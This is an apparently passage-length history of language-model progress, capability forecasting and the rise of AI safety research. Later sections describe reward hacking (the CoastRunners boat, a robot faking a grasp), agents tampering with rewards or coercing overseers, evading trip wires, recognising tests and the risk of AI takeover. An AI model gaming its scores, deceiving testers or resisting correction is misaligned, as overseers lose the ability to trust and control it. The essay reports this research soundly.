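AlphaGo could only play Go. Burden and colleagues note that most deep-learning systems stayed similarly narrow, and that language models were the main exception. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had learned from about eight million web pages. It could continue a news story for several paragraphs. It also made rough attempts at translating and summarizing, though it had been trained only to predict text.

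GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Users could give it a new task by describing it or by including a few examples in the prompt, without any further training. When the prompt contained some worked sums, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. Nobody had programmed either model to add. Burden and colleagues note that the same model could also write essays and poems, answer questions and hold conversations, and they see such models as the first approach to general-purpose systems. They also found these models inconsistent in their reasoning, often biased and not very useful for practical work.

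ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a smaller technical step. OpenAI had further trained a successor of GPT-3, using people's ratings of its answers, to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The surprise this time was its popularity, with a million people signing up within five days. Researchers who had ignored language models could now test one on their own specialty in an afternoon. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Image generation had also advanced. In 2011 Daniel Burfoot had thought convincing computer-generated photographs of Manhattan streets were impossibly distant, but by the time ChatGPT appeared anyone could generate one by typing a sentence.

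### Scaling laws

Until about 2020, a forecast of AI progress was mostly a guess about when somebody would have the next good idea. In January of that year Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found a regularity that made part of the forecast a matter of arithmetic. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. When model size and data grew in the right proportion, the loss fell as a power of the computing used in training:

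L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to the data. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range of computing. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that OpenAI's method used too little data for the size of its models, but DeepMind's better method still gave a smooth curve.

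A company could therefore train some small models, draw a line through their results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Because money buys computing, anyone who could guess how much companies would spend could also guess roughly how much better their models would get at predicting text. Spending was rising quickly. Burden and colleagues write that the computing used for the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, though a graph they reproduce shows it doubling every 5.7 months until about 2015 and every 9.9 months after that. Even at the slowest of these rates, computing multiplied by 2.3 each year, compared with about 1.4 in the decades before 2012.

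But the exponent is small, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. The formula also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss, so even researchers who fully trusted it could be surprised by the next model's abilities. The loss fell only slightly between the 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, but accuracy at arithmetic rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

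### Goals that nobody writes down

Deep learning also changed what people worried about. Wiener and Bostrom had mostly imagined someone writing down a goal for a machine and getting it wrong. The designers of a neural network choose the data, the network's structure and a score, rather than writing a goal into the program. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to improve the score. If the finished system has anything like a goal, it is somewhere in those numbers, which researchers can still only partly interpret.

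This adds a second way to fail. Wiener described the first, in which the score may not match what people want, as with the bottle factory. But even a perfect score only rewards what a system does during training. If the treasure in every practice level of a video game lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent that looks for treasure and an agent that simply runs to the right will get the same points, so training could produce either one. Nobody will know which until the treasure is somewhere else. Bostrom's suspicion that a weak machine might behave well only until it became strong, which many engineers had found far-fetched, is harder to dismiss when good behaviour in tests is most of the evidence they have.

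Samuel had replied to Wiener that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. Deep learning also weakened this argument considerably. For example, an OpenAI model learned to add two-digit numbers although nobody there had written a rule for doing so.

Language models eased one of the older fears, that an AI would misunderstand what people asked for. They learn a great deal about what people mean from their training text, so they are unlikely to misinterpret a request for paperclips. Burden and colleagues also argued that the models merely completed text and were not trying to achieve anything in the world. But a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it, and companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which again gives the system a score to maximise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue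 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this training with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

By 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had commented on Kruel's interviews in 2011, was a young professor at Berkeley. His research group had helped create MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model that August solved 6.9% of them. Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) would be each June through 2025.

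Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their forecast. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that prediction had seemed too bold to Steinhardt when he first read it. Later in 2022 he gave a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), about what people should and should not conclude from the error.

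The miss on MATH was partly due to timing. Google announced the record-breaking model on the day the forecasts came due, and a day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecasts would have looked too high. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, where they predicted 57% and the best model reached 68%. Reliability was improving more slowly than capability, and the forecasters expected too much on a test of robustness, which measures how well a model recognises images that someone has altered to fool it.

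Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, but nobody had registered predictions that could test this. He recalled someone telling his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because it was so far beyond what any model could do. He then registered his own forecast for 2023 and this time slightly overestimated progress on MATH, suggesting that people could adjust after being badly surprised.

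### What junior AI professionals predicted for 2025

By the end of 2024, some forecasters assumed that AI would progress rapidly. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict how AI would develop in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results after the year ended. Of the 421 respondents, about 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less, so most respondents were new to the field. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

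| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
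| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents forecast benchmark results well, except in hacking, but were less accurate about effects in the wider world. They expected half the revenue that the companies earned. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

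AI Digest found its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so the share who feared extinction reflects the views of people who follow AI forecasts, not of junior researchers in general. Their record on benchmarks doesn't confirm the rest of their views either, because those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, disagree in this way because they differ on how much a benchmark reveals about real work.

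### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure in 2025 that is easier to interpret than a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do each task, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Then an AI agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

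p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace later rose to a doubling every four months on METR's original graph, according to Newsroom America. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some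 abilities were still growing exponentially.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow only elevenfold. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If the four-month trend continued from there, the horizon would reach 768 hours by early 2028, which is nearly five months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether it will, but this calculation explains why the graph has alarmed so many people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who described the graph as many people's introduction to the argument that AI will matter a great deal.

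In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data behind METR's time-horizon graph, covering 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however one treated the human timings. Systematic errors in those timings could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon.

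Even forecasters who know the graph well have struggled to predict it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the end of the year. Little more than a month later, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

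### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In its scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

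The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on it for research than have the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

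Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even using their most aggressive model. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even METR and Anthropic researchers, who saw that evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

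In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. For an explosion to follow, better AI must do more research, the research must not stall for lack of computing to run experiments, and the results must improve AI enough to keep the cycle accelerating. This is the fourth step of Good's argument. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that scarce computing prevents all large speed-ups, but scarce computing could still become the limit later.

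### Does any of this bear on losing control?

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still not be worried. Benchmarks measure whether a model can finish an assigned task, and a model that finishes longer tasks may be just as obedient as its predecessor. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis even supports the sceptic, because it implies that greater intelligence is not in itself evidence of a bad goal.

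Other critics doubt that the scores measure useful ability. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike most jobs. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

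The usual reply is that ability determines how much damage a bad goal can do. A model that can only write a few paragraphs can't resist correction, whatever goal it has learned, but one that can work unsupervised for months might be able to. On this view, the time horizon is a rough guide to how long people have left to solve the alignment problem. Naam's gap may not add much time, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But that figure holds only if real-world ability grows as fast as benchmark scores, and Naam's data suggest that it is growing much more slowly.

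The reply explains why a bad goal would matter more in a stronger system, but it doesn't show that the system would have one. Lifland and colleagues make that claim separately when they write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Evidence for that claim has to come from studying how trained systems behave.

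## Turning the worry into machine-learning research

In early 2013, a doctoral student who wanted to study how a learning machine might end up with the wrong goal had few papers to build on and almost nowhere to submit a new one. The arguments were in blog posts and works of philosophy, while papers at machine-learning conferences needed a theorem or an experiment. By the end of 2017, such a student could choose from a published list of problems, submit a paper to a workshop on them, or apply to a research centre in Berkeley that specialised in them. A few senior professors helped make this change, but researchers early in their careers did much of the technical work.

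### Stuart Russell's advocacy

Many students knew Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. On 9 August 2013 he chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" in Beijing at IJCAI, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2013) described as the main international gathering of AI researchers. His slides, *The Future of AI*, started from researchers' own ambition to build intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and their belief that they can. He quoted Good on the last invention people need to make, and wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last event in it.

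The panel took place on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed talks, and the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013), Joanna Bryson, a panellist from the University of Bath, remembered a full hall and an argument about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. One optimist said that past catastrophes had destroyed only particular groups, and Bryson replied that groups were getting bigger. She recalled that Russell wanted AI researchers to follow the biologists who had pressed for an end to biological weapons, the precedent Joy had used in 2000, and to do better than the physicists.

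Russell explained what was holding researchers back in an interview with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the risks of AI. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, also took part. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that many in the field associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. He said that some took any mention of risk as an attack on their work, and that most had more immediate projects. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and he suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to start building one. He expected useful results to take a few years, and thought government funders were unlikely to fund the work before then.

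He also told GiveWell that reinforcement learning would not avoid the difficulty of writing down a goal. Someone still has to define the condition that triggers the reward, and a bad definition can cause the same trouble as a badly written goal.

In April 2014 Russell published an article on the danger of advanced AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. The following year he gave a public lecture in Cambridge. Its abstract, in CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), called for a "fundamental reorientation of the field". His standing mattered less to the young researchers who were building neural networks. In Montreal, Krueger was excited that Russell had spoken out, but people around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written kind that machine learning had replaced.

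### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who had been writing about the risks for years. An open letter published at about the same time had more than 70 signatures by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It eventually collected more than 11,000.

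The Future of Life Institute's mildly worded letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Krueger had complained that the accompanying list of priorities understated the urgency, but the range of signatories suggests that the mild wording helped the letter gain broad support. The institute also listed Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, both still graduate students, among the prominent signatories.

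Within days Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. That July, Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million. Musk provided most of the money. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000.

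The projects ranged from the economics of automation to human control over weapons. Several, including those led by Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans, dealt with how a machine could learn what people value. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president and a member of its 2008–09 panel, received a grant to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated.

The average award was about $190,000, enough to support one or two students for a few years. Open Philanthropy called the programme the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject, but reported that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, possibly because the organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. The money had not yet reached many of the people building the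 systems that were advancing fastest. Dario Amodei, one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted, did work on such systems, and a year later he helped write the paper that drew more of those researchers to the subject.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. None of its six authors was a professor. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, were still doctoral students. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just finished his doctorate at Berkeley. The other three worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Dario Amodei had received a doctorate in physics in 2011 and had moved into machine learning only a few years before the paper, Chris Olah had no university degree, and Dan Mané was a software engineer.

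"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the finished system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Most of its examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | The goal covers the task and ignores everything else |
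| Avoiding reward hacking | Disable its own vision, if it earns reward for seeing no mess | The robot can score well without doing the task |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers | People know what they want but cannot check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways of mopping | Trial and error includes errors nobody can afford |
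| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The new setting differs from the training data |

A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but the office contains too many other breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment and showed how the obvious versions fail. If the penalty measures how much the office has changed from its original state, the robot will also try to stop anyone else from changing it. One alternative compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

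Another idea was to penalise the robot's empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. This is a poor guide to how much damage the agent can do. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A robot with this penalty might also smash a vase to remove its ability to smash it later.

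Reward hacking has several causes. One is that a measure that normally tracks success can stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. The amount of bleach an office cleaner uses may be a fair sign of how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another is that any reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a circuit, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it. When a person supplies the reward, such an agent would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them". Amodei and colleagues found this kind of reward hacking particularly worrying and hard to avoid.

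For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and has to find signs that predict it and are easier to obtain. The cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is nearly as informative as a detailed inspection. It would gain nothing by hiding the mess under a rug, because the occasional inspection would expose the trick. Researchers had already studied exploration and distributional shift for years, so Amodei and colleagues reviewed that large literature and asked how well it applied to newer systems.

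"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments, which made it especially useful to students. To study side effects, a student could build a simple simulated room with vases scattered in it, ask an agent to move a block across the room, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases without being told to. For distributional shift, the paper suggested a speech recogniser that can detect when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. A reviewer could judge either experiment without an opinion about superintelligence.

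The authors chose this approach deliberately. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without "extreme scenarios", which tended to produce imprecise speculation. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". But the authors knew Bostrom's argument well, and had rewritten part of it for colleagues who would not have read *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy counted four of them as friends and technical advisers, a Future of Life Institute grant had paid for part of Christiano's work, and Legg and Krueger had commented on drafts.

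### The boat that never finished the race

Six months later, OpenAI published an example of reward hacking that anybody could watch. In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats round a course. They earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximize its score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

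The agent found a lagoon off the main route where three targets kept reappearing, and it learned to steer in a circle timed to hit each one as it reappeared. Jack Clark and Amodei explained in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

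DeepMind (2020) later described this as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Designers can prevent this by giving each position a fixed value and rewarding the agent only for the change in value when it moves. The targets in the boat race gave points again on every lap. If the boat had instead earned points for moving forward along the course and lost the same number for moving back, a full circle would have earned nothing.

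This is very close to Wiener's 1960 warning. As with his bottle factory and war machine, the score only stands in for the purpose, and the machine optimizes for exactly that score.

Wiener had to ask readers to imagine a machine that nobody could yet build, and they could answer, as Samuel did, that he had misunderstood machines. OpenAI had a working example in the boat, with a video and a score. Other researchers could train their own agents, change the reward and find out whether the fault went away. Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies: letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, and training it on many racing games so that it would learn that finishing usually matters. They also pointed out how these could fail. For example, an agent that learned from games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might also leave the road where doing so was disastrous.

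Wiener also feared that operators would step in too late or would not know when to, which the boat does not illustrate. Anyone watching it for a minute could see the problem, and the agent could not prevent OpenAI from ending the game. The experiment is good evidence that learning systems exploit badly chosen scores, but it provides no evidence that people would lose control of such a system.

### Workshops, and a centre at Berkeley

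In December 2015, NIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. Several speakers thought human-level AI was too distant to discuss, but Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, a report for the Future of Life Institute, found that the disagreement was mostly about when safety research should start. Even Andrew Ng was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it.

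Students needed a place to publish as well as a symposium where people could argue. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held in New York that June at ICML, another leading conference. The organisers included Dietterich and two researchers from MIRI, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. In the call for papers, they asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked in the past would keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and how people could monitor a large system well enough to step in when something went wrong. They thus presented Wiener's worry about operators as an engineering question, with self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples.

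A second workshop under the same name, at NIPS in December 2016, included 29 papers. CSER (2016), which co-sponsored it, saw the workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers a place to publish. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) listed the papers she thought relevant to long-term safety, most of them about inverse reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour what reward the person seems to be pursuing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed a cooperative version with Russell and two colleagues. In their version, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, for instance by showing it how to make coffee instead of just making it as fast as possible.

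This also gave researchers a new way to study Bostrom's off-switch problem. A robot that is certain of its goal does worse by that goal if it is switched off, but a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off, because it can treat the attempt as evidence that it is doing something wrong. At the NIPS workshop, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell presented a poster on the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant. By the end of 2016, students were publishing mathematical models of a question that Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had thought was crazy.

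Many of these students worked in Russell's circle, which formally became the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Its investigators included Selman and two roboticists, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. According to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, Russell thought that having designers specify robots' values "would probably be a disaster", and wanted robots to learn values by observing people.

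Open Philanthropy (2016) knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers on it, and that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the topic within machine learning. It estimated only a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

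### Learning from human preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody to demonstrate the task, which is hard for tasks such as controlling a simulated one-legged creature. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave people the easier job of saying which of two attempts looked better, so nobody had to perform the task or specify how to score it. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, wrote the paper together. The introduction cites Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from human values, and presents the method as a step towards dealing with that danger.

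The system does three things at once:

1. An agent acts in a game or simulation, trying to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices and supplies the reward that the agent pursues.

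The predictor relies on a formula that connects rewards with choices:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total reward that the network predicts for clip A, and P is the chance that a person will prefer A to B. If the two totals are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1, and to 88% if A is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person would answer at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

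People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which needed about 5,500 comparisons each. The method came close to ordinary training on some games, but with human feedback it failed to get past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and at the American minimum wage the labour for one game would have cost about $36.

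The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright. The researchers could not see how to write a formula that would reward a backflip, but they could recognise one. The robot learned from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

The basic idea came from earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, which Christiano and colleagues cited. They reduced the amount of human feedback it required enough to make it practical for deep learning. In principle, the method also addresses the boat problem, because anyone comparing a clip of a boat circling in flames with one of a boat racing would prefer the racing boat. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT.

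Reward hacking still occurred, though. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Continuing to ask people for comparisons during training helped. A harder problem is that the method rewards whatever looks good to the person watching. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

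### The six authors since 2016

By 2026 several of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were among the most influential people in AI. Amodei and Olah were both founders of Anthropic. Amodei became its chief executive and, in 2026, called for a slowdown. Olah became known for his work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Schulman helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and left in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, a new company. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Mané left Google and started SourceCred, an open-source project for rewarding people who contribute to online communities.

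The paper does not fully explain these careers, since four of the six researchers already worked at Google Brain or OpenAI when it appeared. But writing about safety clearly did not do the harm to their careers that a student in 2013 might have feared.

Christiano stayed closest to the original worry. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and was head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing the training method behind ChatGPT, a stronger claim than he and his co-authors made in 2017.

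That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, records that he meant AI systems would be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon afterwards. He also put the risk of a takeover in the following year alone at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

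These are one person's estimates, but Christiano's reasons go back to his early work. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

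### Whether the original concern was lost

Reviewers accepted the new work partly because it left out Bostrom's central fear, a machine clever enough to foresee people's attempts to correct it and prevent them. Experimental research depends on failures that people can see, repeat and fix, and they could do none of these with a failure of that kind. A field that rewards publishable experiments could therefore become very good at preventing accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, but learn little about the case that had first worried people. "Safety" also became a label broad enough to cover a paper on speech recognition in noisy rooms, whose authors might have written it anyway and never thought about human extinction.

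Other critics thought the 2016 list was too far removed from the present. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three problems from the list with real cases to find what their definitions had missed about how systems fail in use. It argued that sorting accidents by the step at which the technical design went wrong leaves out important parts of the problem.

Amodei and colleagues' answer to the first objection was that practical work on modern systems should be useful against many possible risks, "both short- and long-term". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, agreed that the problems mattered both for cleaning robots and for applications with much higher stakes. A robot that covers up a mess and a superintelligence that deceives its overseers would both exploit the gap between what people want and what they can check. Methods that fail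 on the robot are unlikely to work on the superintelligence, so testing them early at least rules some out. But a method that works on a simple agent may still fail on one that understands the test.

The technical sections of the 2016 paper still included some of the older fear. Besides the passage on agents that might coerce the people who reward them, the paper discussed "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system so that they can catch an agent exploiting them. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and go on doing harm in less obvious ways. Nobody could test this on the agents of 2016, which could not detect that they were being watched. Ten years later, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported Christiano telling his Toronto audience that AI systems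 can recognise when people are testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour in response.

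## How the rest of the field replied

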